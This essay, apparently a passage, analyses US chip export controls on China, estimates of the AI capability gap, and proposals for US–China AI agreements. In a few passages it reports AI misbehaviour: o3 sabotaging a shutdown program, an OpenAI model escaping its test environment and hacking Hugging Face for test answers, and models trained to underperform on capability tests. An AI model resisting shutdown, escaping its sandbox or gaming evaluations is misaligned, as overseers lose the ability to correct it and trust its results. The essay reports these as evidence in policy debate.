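In April 2025 the same administration required a licence to sell the H20 to China and refused Nvidia one, but that summer it agreed to allow sales if the government received 15 per cent of the proceeds. In December Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, if the government received a 25 per cent cut. To allow this, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for the H200 and similar chips. The chips must first go from Taiwan to the United States for testing, and the government collects its share as an import tariff when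 they arrive. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that Congress has forbidden fees on export licences, so a court might find the arrangement illegal.

By May 2026 the Bureau had reportedly approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. But Beijing runs its own approval process for foreign AI chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), an estimated 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong that November, pending Chinese permission to enter.

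The latest change, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that work together count as one, and those already serving Chinese companies at that scale have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. The Bureau used the same rule to formally abolish most of the Diffusion Rule.

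The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), includes an unusual statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Congressional Research Service takes this as a sign that the Bureau acted under pressure from the rest of the government.

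Since 2025, Washington has banned one chip and allowed it again, approved a better one, and dropped a worldwide system and replaced part of it 18 months later. McGuire calls the policy incoherent. People who doubt that the United States can hold a lead could cite the same record, because McGuire's argument depends on the policy staying strict for years under presidents with different priorities.

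### Leaks

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Individual cases show that smuggling happens, but not on what scale. In October 2026, for example, an Israeli security firm reportedly found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which are banned from export to China, in the network of state-owned China Telecom. Huawei also used other design companies as fronts to get TSMC to make parts for its Ascend AI chips.

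Renting chips through the cloud has probably mattered more than smuggling them, and until recently it was mostly legal. McGuire told Mallaby in the CFR podcast that DeepSeek could train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud without anyone breaking the law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls the cloud a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips. A bill that passed the House in January 2026 would extend export controls to remote access.

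Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, reportedly provided $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to sites in Southeast Asia that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent used. American investigators are looking into whether it also diverted chips into China. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in June 2025, but shipping data reportedly show Nvidia products reaching companies linked to Megaspeed after that. In September 2026 Tencent signed a five-year lease for Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia, but Oracle cancelled it two months later under pressure from the Trump administration. Nvidia then told its cloud customers to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies.

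Chips rented through the cloud do less lasting damage to the American position than smuggled ones, because a cloud company can cut off a customer but nobody can recall a chip once it is in China. McGuire said some people had defended cloud access on these grounds. Mallaby objected that a cloud company can only cut off customers it can identify, and a Chinese developer could rent through a front company.

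The third leak comes from delay, because new controls take months to write and companies that see them coming buy as much as they can first. CSIS reported in 2022 that Chinese factories had been buying chipmaking machines far faster than demand justified. Distributors routinely hold more of Nvidia's chips than they expect to sell, so Chinese buyers can draw on the surplus before a ban takes effect. Stockpiles run out or become obsolete, though a chipmaking machine can stay useful for many years if its owner can get parts.

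### How far behind China is

Mallaby put the capability gap at three to six months in the podcast, and McGuire put it at eight months in his essay, but neither explained how he arrived at his number. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published an estimate and explained its method. It combined the results of many tests into one score for each model, then measured how long Chinese models took to reach scores that American models had achieved. From 2023 the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen.

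These estimates don't really conflict, because the gap grows each time an American company releases a much better model and shrinks when a Chinese one catches up. They do share some weaknesses. They compare publicly available models, and American companies have stronger ones they haven't released. A developer can also train a model to do well on the kinds of questions in tests, which makes it look closer to the frontier than its users would find it. All three estimates predate Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026.

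### How much computing power China has

McGuire estimated chip production more carefully. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he multiplied the number of chips each country's leading company makes by the power of each chip. For 2025, he put Nvidia's production at about 5 million chips, each five to six times as powerful as Huawei's. The Commerce Department said Huawei could make 200,000 chips that year, and a Bloomberg report implied about 300,000. At the higher number, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would be roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's.

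The number of Huawei chips is the least certain part of the calculation. It depends on how many chips work when they leave the factory, how many survive packaging, and how much of the factory's capacity Huawei reserves for phones, none of which is public. Estimates for 2025 reached into the millions, which would have raised Huawei's share several times over.

In the 2026 podcast McGuire said Huawei would reach about 4 per cent of Nvidia's output that year on the most generous assumptions. He said Huawei's best chip was about a fifth as powerful as Nvidia's, which implies that Huawei makes one chip for every five of Nvidia's. Based on Huawei's own plans, he expected Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's in two years. To stay at 4 per cent, Huawei would then have to make about two chips for every three of Nvidia's, 3.4 times the earlier ratio.

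According to the essay, China will produce about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American companies. This is lower than the 4 per cent figure for Huawei, even though Huawei is only part of China's industry. One reason is that the American total includes AI chips designed by Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. The 2 per cent may also be McGuire's best guess, while the 4 per cent is a ceiling.

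Both figures count only the chips China makes, but Chinese developers can use many more. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the research firm TrendForce that domestic chips would make up half of China's AI chip market in 2026, with imports making up the rest. Chinese companies can also use chips they rent in Malaysia or Thailand. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its best chips in 2026, each slightly weaker than an H100. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100 and more memory, so letting in the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would give China at least as much computing power as that whole year's output.

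### Whether the controls bite harder over time

DeepSeek is the case that critics of the controls cite most often. In January 2025, more than two years after the first rules, it released a model that came close to the best American ones. Mallaby said he began to doubt the controls then. McGuire replied that the release hadn't surprised him, because a developer could still make a fairly advanced model with relatively few chips. He expected the controls to hurt China more as training needed more computing power. By 2027 or 2028, he said, China might not have enough chips of its own to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

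DeepSeek's success is poor evidence about how a strict ban would work. The company trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to get around the 2022 rule and could legally sell to China until late 2023. Training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the 10^26 reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. DeepSeek showed that good engineers could do a lot with a modest number of nearly top-quality chips, but not what they could do without such chips, or whether they could keep up once the leading training runs were a hundred times larger.

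Kimi K3 should have been a better test because it came out 18 months later, when the controls had had longer to work. But Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, probably for training. Another report said it might also have had about 20,000 H200s through Alibaba. If these reports are right, Kimi K3 is evidence that the controls leaked, but it does not show whether a Chinese company could build such a model without foreign chips. McGuire said in the CFR podcast that DeepSeek's leaders, Alibaba and other Chinese companies all said a shortage of computing power was holding them back.

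McGuire's argument also needs one refinement. Larger training runs don't widen the gap by themselves. If both countries' computing power grew tenfold, China would be able to train a model ten times larger too, and would reach each milestone as many months late as before. The gap widens only if China's share falls. The effective compute example from the discussion of sharing gives a rough idea of how much. With the same methods on both sides, the follower's delay in months is:

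delay = 12 × log(1 / follower's share of the leader's chips) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Follower's share of the leader's chips | Delay if effective compute grows 10 times a year | Delay if it grows 100 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 5.7 months | 2.9 months |
| 10 per cent | 12 months | 6 months |
| 2 per cent | 20 months | 10 months |

The growth rates are invented, but the table helps in judging McGuire's claim that much tighter controls could stretch the lead from eight months to 18 or 24. If controls left China with only the 2 per cent it makes itself, and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the shortage of chips would put it 20 months behind. At 10 per cent, it would be 12 months behind. His claim is therefore plausible if the loopholes close almost completely.

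An actual gap of eight months corresponds to a share of about 22 per cent. Chinese developers must therefore have access to far more chips than China makes, or be making up for the shortage by using clever methods, distilling other models and concentrating their chips on their best models. Probably all of these are true. The right-hand column shows another difficulty for McGuire, which is that if AI speeds up AI research, the same shortage of chips produces a shorter delay, though the leader gains more from every month it is ahead.

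### Whether a longer lead would bring China to negotiate

McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind about limits on AI. Washington could let China catch up and hope it behaves well, wait for a disaster that frightens both sides, or apply "maximum pressure" through export controls until the gap is wide. He recommends the last because he expects that if China were quickly falling behind, it would want limits on American AI. He argues that China would then comply for fear that superior American models would help Washington catch it cheating.

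China's reaction to earlier pressure is the best available evidence. In September 2025 the Bureau extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted companies. The next month Beijing announced sweeping licence requirements for rare earths and other materials that American factories need, and exports of some of these materials nearly stopped. In November Washington suspended its rule in return for China suspending the new requirements, and the American suspension now runs to January 2027. Pressure did get Beijing to bargain, but over the controls themselves, the one subject McGuire wants to keep out of the talks. China slowed exports of these materials again before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026.

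A longer lead would give China more to fear from American AI, but China would keep its hold on rare earths. It could use that hold to demand chips instead of limits on AI. McGuire could answer that the United States conceded too soon and should first find other suppliers of rare earths, which would take years.

China was trying to build its own chip industry before the US imposed controls. In 2014 its government adopted a plan to lead the world in every part of the industry by 2030. Critics of "maximum pressure" usually argue that it drives China to make its own chips, and that the controls will stop working once it can. The controls have made China's effort more urgent and given Chinese suppliers more customers. Beijing now requires companies that build or expand chip factories to buy at least half their machines from Chinese suppliers. It also decides which companies may buy which Nvidia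 chips, partly to protect demand for Huawei's.

So far these efforts have produced less than the headlines suggest. In 2023 Huawei surprised Washington with a phone whose 7-nanometre processor came from a Chinese factory, well past the 14-nanometre limit. But AI chips are larger and harder to make without faults. In 2019 Huawei designed what was on paper the world's most powerful AI chip, which TSMC could still make at the time. After losing access to TSMC, McGuire says, Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, and its published plans showed nothing better than its current best before the end of 2027. He considers the most advanced chipmaking machines the hardest thing in the world for China to copy. Self-reliance is therefore a weak objection to controls over the next two or three years, but a much stronger one over ten or fifteen. McGuire's plan works only if the lead lasts long enough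 for Beijing to conclude that it can't catch up, and Beijing may never conclude that if it can see its own industry improving.

### What happened with CoCom

The United States has tried to hold a technological lead over a rival superpower before. In 1949 it and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. Most NATO members and Japan took part. CoCom was not based on a treaty and lasted until 1994.

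Whether the Cold War controls on exports to the Soviet Union worked is still in dispute. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for the controls on China, cites a 1978 estimate that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The estimate came from Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort and so had an incentive to judge it favorably. Soon afterwards the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in using integrated circuits for weapons. In the best-known violation, the Japanese company Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold Moscow milling machines for making submarine propellers. By 1987 American analysts had noticed that Soviet submarines were much quieter and harder to track.

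The study argues that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not absorb or spread the technology it obtained. China's companies are much better at this, so a leak of the same size should help China more. CoCom's lists kept growing as officials moved from banning particular products to protecting the know-how behind them, and the longer lists strained relations with allies. The controls on China have grown in the same way since 2022. Japan and the Netherlands have restricted sales of their most advanced chipmaking machines, but they still license some sales that US officials would rather stop. They also generally don't control what buyers do with the machines afterwards.

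The present controls have a better chokepoint than CoCom did, because five companies make most of the machines needed to produce advanced chips. CoCom had to police computers, telecommunications, machine tools and much else from many suppliers. However, Washington now faces a more capable opponent than it did in the Cold War.

CoCom's history is also relevant to McGuire's hope that a lead will produce an agreement. For much of the Cold War, the Soviet Union was further behind in electronics than he wants China to be in AI. It still matched the United States in long-range missiles, and the first treaties limiting those came when the two sides were roughly level. The closest parallel to his plan began in 1983, when President Ronald Reagan announced a programme to build defences against nuclear missiles. Moscow feared that American computers and sensors might eventually make it work. At a meeting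 with Reagan in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered enormous cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would keep the programme in the laboratory for ten years.

So a lead, or the fear of one, did push the weaker side to make a generous offer. Reagan rejected it because he would not give up his missile defence programme, and the summit ended without an agreement. He and Gorbachev signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles the following year, after Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to missile defence. If an 18-month lead in AI had the same effect on Beijing, an American president would have to accept limits on the technology that had produced the offer to reach an agreement, just when the United States had most to lose from those limits.

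## The case for a joint agreement against the spread of dangerous AI

McGuire would widen the American lead before negotiating. Mallaby, his colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants Washington to seek an agreement now, and would consider loosening the chip controls, but only in exchange for one. He now worries less about China having powerful AI than about criminals and terrorists having it.

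### Two dangers and two remedies

Mallaby argues that the superpowers dealt with two nuclear dangers separately during the Cold War. They avoided war with each other through deterrence, since each could destroy the other. They built a system of inspections, and then the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, to keep the bomb from spreading. He told The Wire China that governments should divide the problem of AI in the same way. Deterrence, perhaps with some agreed limits, would manage the rivalry with China, and a joint agreement would keep the most dangerous models away from everyone else.

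He considers the rivalry less urgent. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, recorded in June 2026, he suggested that a slightly stronger China might even make war less likely, because the only country to drop atomic bombs did so when no other country had them. That is a single case, and the United States kept its monopoly for another four years without using a bomb again. But he can defend his proposal without this argument if he shows that stopping the spread would protect Americans more than a few extra months of lead would.

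Mallaby also rejects the idea that whoever first builds AI that can improve itself will gain a permanent lead. The head of a major laboratory told him that chip controls had to slow China for only three or four years, because by then the race would be over. Mallaby calls this belief the "singularity delusion". He expects companies and armies to take a long time to put even a brilliant model to work. Leading laboratories already use their models to write much of the code for the next ones, however, and if he is wrong, trading away chip controls could be a terrible mistake.

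He considers the matter urgent because of open-weight models. When hackers used Claude and ChatGPT in a large attack in Mexico, Anthropic and OpenAI cut them off. Neither company could have done so if the hackers had been running a downloaded model.

A longer American lead would only postpone this problem. Anthropic disclosed its Mythos model in April 2026. If Chinese developers trail by eight months and keep publishing their weights, anyone could download something similar from about December 2026. A 15-month gap would move the date to July 2027, and the 24-month gap that McGuire hopes for would move it to April 2028. The delay would be useful because software companies could repair the flaws such models find. But American models would keep improving in the meantime, and open equivalents of the newer models would follow.

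### The bargain Mallaby proposes

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Mallaby would offer countries advanced AI on similar terms, provided that nobody published the weights of dangerous models. The American and Chinese governments would each review frontier models before release, roughly as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and control how developers released them.

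Mallaby argues that other countries would have to go along because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology. He would also offer them an incentive to cooperate. A European company that relies on an American model has reason to fear that a US president might cut it off, so Mallaby would let a country hold its own "kill switch", the means of cutting off a model's users, if it had a responsible safety institute to operate it.

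China would give up more than the nuclear comparison suggests. Its companies attract users by publishing their models' weights, and Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) puts downloads of Chinese open models above 10 billion. Beijing has also presented open models as a benefit to developing countries, which would notice if it withdrew them. Mallaby admits this would be "a big regime shift".

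China's government polices its internet closely and does not want criminals to have a model like Mythos. Mallaby expects it to restrict such models at home for its own reasons. When his interviewer asked whether that would make an agreement unnecessary, Mallaby answered that Beijing might keep a model from its own citizens but still let a company publish it abroad, where it would mostly disrupt Western networks.

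Mallaby answers the objection that China can't be trusted by pointing out that Washington made deals with Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader who put missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev agreed to the hotline and the test ban in 1963, though he had lost power by the time of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mallaby isn't sure China would accept a bargain on AI, but he thinks it would be a mistake not to try.

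### McGuire's answers

McGuire accepts much of this argument. He told Mallaby in the CFR podcast that no government wants a model in circulation that makes biological weapons easy to build, and he agreed that the United States might need its own rules on open models, whatever China does. But he objects to what the United States would have to give up for a joint agreement and to the order of the steps.

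He argued that if the bargain is in China's interest, Washington shouldn't have to offer advanced technology to secure it. Mallaby could reply that both countries would benefit but the agreement would burden China more, and that looser chip controls would compensate for this. The best Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed, so a ban on publishing models would disrupt Chinese companies far more.

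McGuire also doubted that Beijing would keep its side of the bargain if the extra computing power let China overtake the United States. This is a good argument against a large and permanent loosening of chip export controls. Washington could instead let China rent chips in the cloud, and cut off access if China published a forbidden model.

His remaining answer is that Washington should settle its own policy first. An American law against open models would raise free speech questions, and companies that profit from such models would fight it. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has delayed or restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI but exempts Chinese open-weight models from its unpublished review system. American closed models therefore face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese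 open ones do.

The two men also disagreed about what China's record on climate change shows. Mallaby pointed to electric cars in Shanghai and solar panel exports as evidence that Washington had been wrong to dismiss China as a partner. McGuire replied that China was also burning more coal each year. Both facts fit a government that helps with a global problem when that suits its industry, and a ban on open models would not suit China's AI industry, at least at first.

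### Telling dangerous AI from useful AI

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who specialises in international treaties, gave Mallaby a different objection. He argued that everyone knows what a nuclear weapon is, and that a civilian reactor looks fundamentally different. Useful and dangerous AI are much harder to tell apart, so a treaty could not easily define what it forbade.

His contrast is slightly oversimplified, since enrichment plants can also serve both purposes, but inspectors can at least measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. A model that finds software flaws for an owner to repair will also find them for a thief to exploit.

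Goldsmith's objection is strongest against a treaty on how people use AI. Mallaby's main rule concerns publication, and anyone can tell that a company has put a model on the internet without inspecting a data centre. Regulators would still have to decide which models were too dangerous to publish. They could test what each model can do, whatever its intended use, and forbid the publication of any that scored above an agreed limit.

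The two governments would still argue over the score, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the test. A government could also deliberately leak a model and blame thieves. McGuire warned that better algorithms might eventually make even a small model on an ordinary computer dangerous, which may be a worse problem.

### A verified slowdown

Mallaby's bargain would leave the two countries free to race each other in private. The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, wants to slow the race. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group was calling for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The group's *AI 2040* presents the scheme, called Plan A, as a recommendation and not a prediction. In its scenario, action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

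The countries would begin by declaring their computing power and pausing new training runs while they negotiated, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each country would then move its chips to licensed data centres, where the other's auditors could check the monitoring equipment. That equipment would take a year or two to develop. American officials could then account for at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips.

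If China had a million H100s, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be 15,000 chips, nearly twice as many as a secret year-long run of 10^26 operations would need. The plan's defenders are trying to make cheating useless, which is easier than making it impossible. They argue that a secret project on that scale could not keep up with the open ones.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explained its reasoning in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80,000 Hours, 2026). He wants governments to forbid sudden leaps in which AI automates AI research, and to make developers publish how they train their models. Companies in several countries would then reach similar levels. He also wants a way to return to the starting point if the deal fails, because otherwise the race would resume with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Each side might therefore hold switches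 that could disable the other's new data centres, or build its own data centres where the rival could destroy them without starting a war. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

Even on this slower path, change would be very fast by ordinary standards. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85 per cent a year by the early 2030s, and only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. The group rejects a permanent pause because it expects that one would eventually collapse and would give secret projects more time to succeed.

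Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls Plan A an arms control deal at the most basic level. But under the plan, American companies would publish their methods and Chinese companies would catch up, which is what McGuire fears most. Kokotajlo sees that as a benefit because he thinks it is dangerous for any company or country to be far ahead.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this makes the plan almost impossible to negotiate. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but those are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If Washington insisted on keeping a decisive lead, Beijing would see the deal as containment. Better verification can't settle a dispute over which country leads.

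Openness might also defeat the slowdown. One commenter on the group's announcement wanted to restrict what researchers publish, warning that they might discover and publish a method so efficient that a dangerous system could run on modest hardware. Controlling large data centres would then achieve little. Another commenter replied that both governments would still know the method, and each could use it secretly. Plan A would try to slow the search for better algorithms, but it couldn't rule out such a discovery.

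The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### The case against any limit

Dodge and Hochberg would reject both proposals. They expect China to cheat, and they call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the contest is over chips, factories, energy and engineers. The United States and its allies control several of these, and Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that this advantage could last five to ten years. They would use that time to deny China as much as possible and to develop AI as fast as possible.

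Dodge and Hochberg's main historical example, the Treaty of Versailles, failed for lack of enforcement rather than the weakness they emphasise. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the treaty but lacked the will to stop it, so better inspections would not have helped. An AI agreement would need penalties that each government expected the other to carry out. The export controls that Dodge and Hochberg prefer would also need credible penalties and years of political will.

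Dodge and Hochberg also cite evidence against their own advice to hurry. In a 2025 experiment, the research group Palisade tested whether models would let people shut them down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it did. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is "incredibly important". But if developers can't reliably control their own models, moving faster is dangerous for both countries, whichever one wins.

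### How much trust a deal needs

These people disagree about how likely China is to keep an agreement, how much harm it would do by breaking one, and how well competition would turn out. A short calculation separates these three judgements.

Let C be the value to the United States of a deal that China keeps, B the value of a deal that China betrays, and R the value of competing without a deal. C is greater than B. If p is the chance that China complies, a deal is worth trying when:

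p × C + (1 − p) × B > R

which is the same as:

p > (R − B) ÷ (C − B)

The numbers below are invented.

| Assumption | C | B | R | Chance of compliance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition goes fairly well | 10 | 0 | 6 | More than 60% |
| Racing is much more dangerous | 10 | 0 | 3 | More than 30% |
| Washington catches cheating early | 10 | 4 | 6 | More than 33% |
| Betrayal costs little more than having no deal | 10 | 5 | 6 | More than 20% |
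| Competition is better than a deal that China keeps | 10 | 0 | 12 | No chance is enough |

Mallaby's bargain could come close to the 20 per cent case. If China published a forbidden model, the United States would be roughly where it would have been without a deal, minus whatever it had given China. If it had given little, B would be only slightly below R, and a deal would be worth trying even with an unreliable partner. But B could be far lower if Washington had handed over enough chips for China to catch up.

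Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, so his R is very low. His proposals for disabling data centres are meant to raise B to R by returning both countries to the race they would have had anyway. Any chance of compliance would justify the attempt if this worked perfectly, but it wouldn't, because American companies could not take back the methods they had published.

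Dodge and Hochberg put the chance that a treaty would limit autocratic governments at "essentially zero". They also expect the United States to obey it while China cheats, so they think B is low. In their view, even a very dangerous race might be better than a deal.

McGuire's first premise, that joint management is much riskier than a significant American lead, corresponds to the last row. If R exceeds C, China's honesty doesn't matter. But competing doesn't guarantee a significant lead. Suppose a large, lasting lead is worth 12 and a race between near-equals is worth 3. If competition has a one-in-three chance of producing the large lead, R is 6, and a deal needs more than a 60 per cent chance of compliance. R exceeds 10 only if the chance of that lead is above 78 per cent.

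A rule against publishing dangerous models could also have a higher C than the joint management McGuire rejected, because it wouldn't involve sharing technology.

### The dispute of September 2026

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help create ways to pace AI development. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent rejected a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Neither government is known to have proposed a pause to the other.

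Four days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging his industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*, reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators and asked Washington to let competitors coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised to match the commitment, and Elon Musk also agreed.

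On 13 September, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that the government could add guardrails but blamed the warnings on "negative forces". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also thought winning would itself help address the risks. That is close to saying that R exceeds C. A Chinese official who took Trump at his word would have little reason to expect him to honour a slowdown.

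Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but he also called a Chinese lead a grave danger and proposed measures to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, including continued limits on chips. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that Guo Jiakun, China's foreign ministry spokesman, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". An editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the newspaper that seeking China's cooperation while trying to hold it back was contradictory.

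Seeking China's help with safety while restricting its computing power isn't necessarily contradictory, if pressure makes China negotiate as McGuire expects. But Amodei didn't answer the question Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raised with the Associated Press, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Mallaby answers that the restrictions become part of the bargain.

Chinese state television had already set out two conditions for talks: the two sides should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition, and Washington should show that any rules would also bind American companies. The Center for American Progress considered the first condition a sensible starting point. It thought the second was already largely met, because US states were investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. However, these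 are actions by state governments, whereas Beijing would be negotiating with Trump.

American companies might race even if China did not exist. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues that Silicon Valley uses China as an excuse and that American companies face the fiercest pressure from one another. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, argues for a rapid détente based on AI arms control, partly because less rivalry between the superpowers would give American companies less reason to behave ruthlessly. If Thorbecke is right, Washington could slow much of the race with domestic rules and could start without Beijing's consent.

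### Whether distrust fulfils itself

A critic quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another. The other country responds in kind, and both end up less safe. On this view, Americans who treat China as an enemy help create the danger they fear. Beijing already distrusted Washington before the chip controls, but the controls and American talk of winning have given it new reasons to doubt that Washington would keep a deal.

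Suppose, for example, that both countries value a kept deal at 10, competition at 6 and betrayal by the other at 0. Each will restrain itself only if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to do the same. If both put the chance at 70 per cent, both hold back, but if they put it at 50 per cent, both compete and each takes the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

But a joint agreement works only if each country would rather keep it than cheat while the other complies. If Beijing stood to gain more from cheating in secret, it would cheat even if it trusted Washington completely. American distrust would then be justified, and reassurance would make things worse. Dodge and Hochberg think China would gain more by cheating. Mallaby disagrees, at least about models that terrorists could use, though he admits that Beijing might gain from releasing such a model abroad. Kokotajlo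 argues that a country racing in secret might lose control of its own AI, which would make cheating worth much less than it seems.

The Center for American Progress argues that self-interest can replace trust. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. Party leaders may think that an American laboratory rushing out a new model is more likely to cause such a disaster than a Chinese one. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another American company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to a test. The center proposed that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the incident and take questions. The briefing would reveal an embarrassing failure, but it would also give Chinese leaders a reason to value restraint even if they don't trust American promises.

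China Books Review's *Before parity* recommends "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation" while the United States is still ahead. Kokotajlo now favours something similar as a first step. Washington would regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules. Beijing could see whether the United States had restrained itself before making any promises of its own. If China refused, the American lead might shrink. Kokotajlo expects the loss to be limited, because he thinks Chinese developers depend so heavily on American advances that slowing the United States would slow them too.
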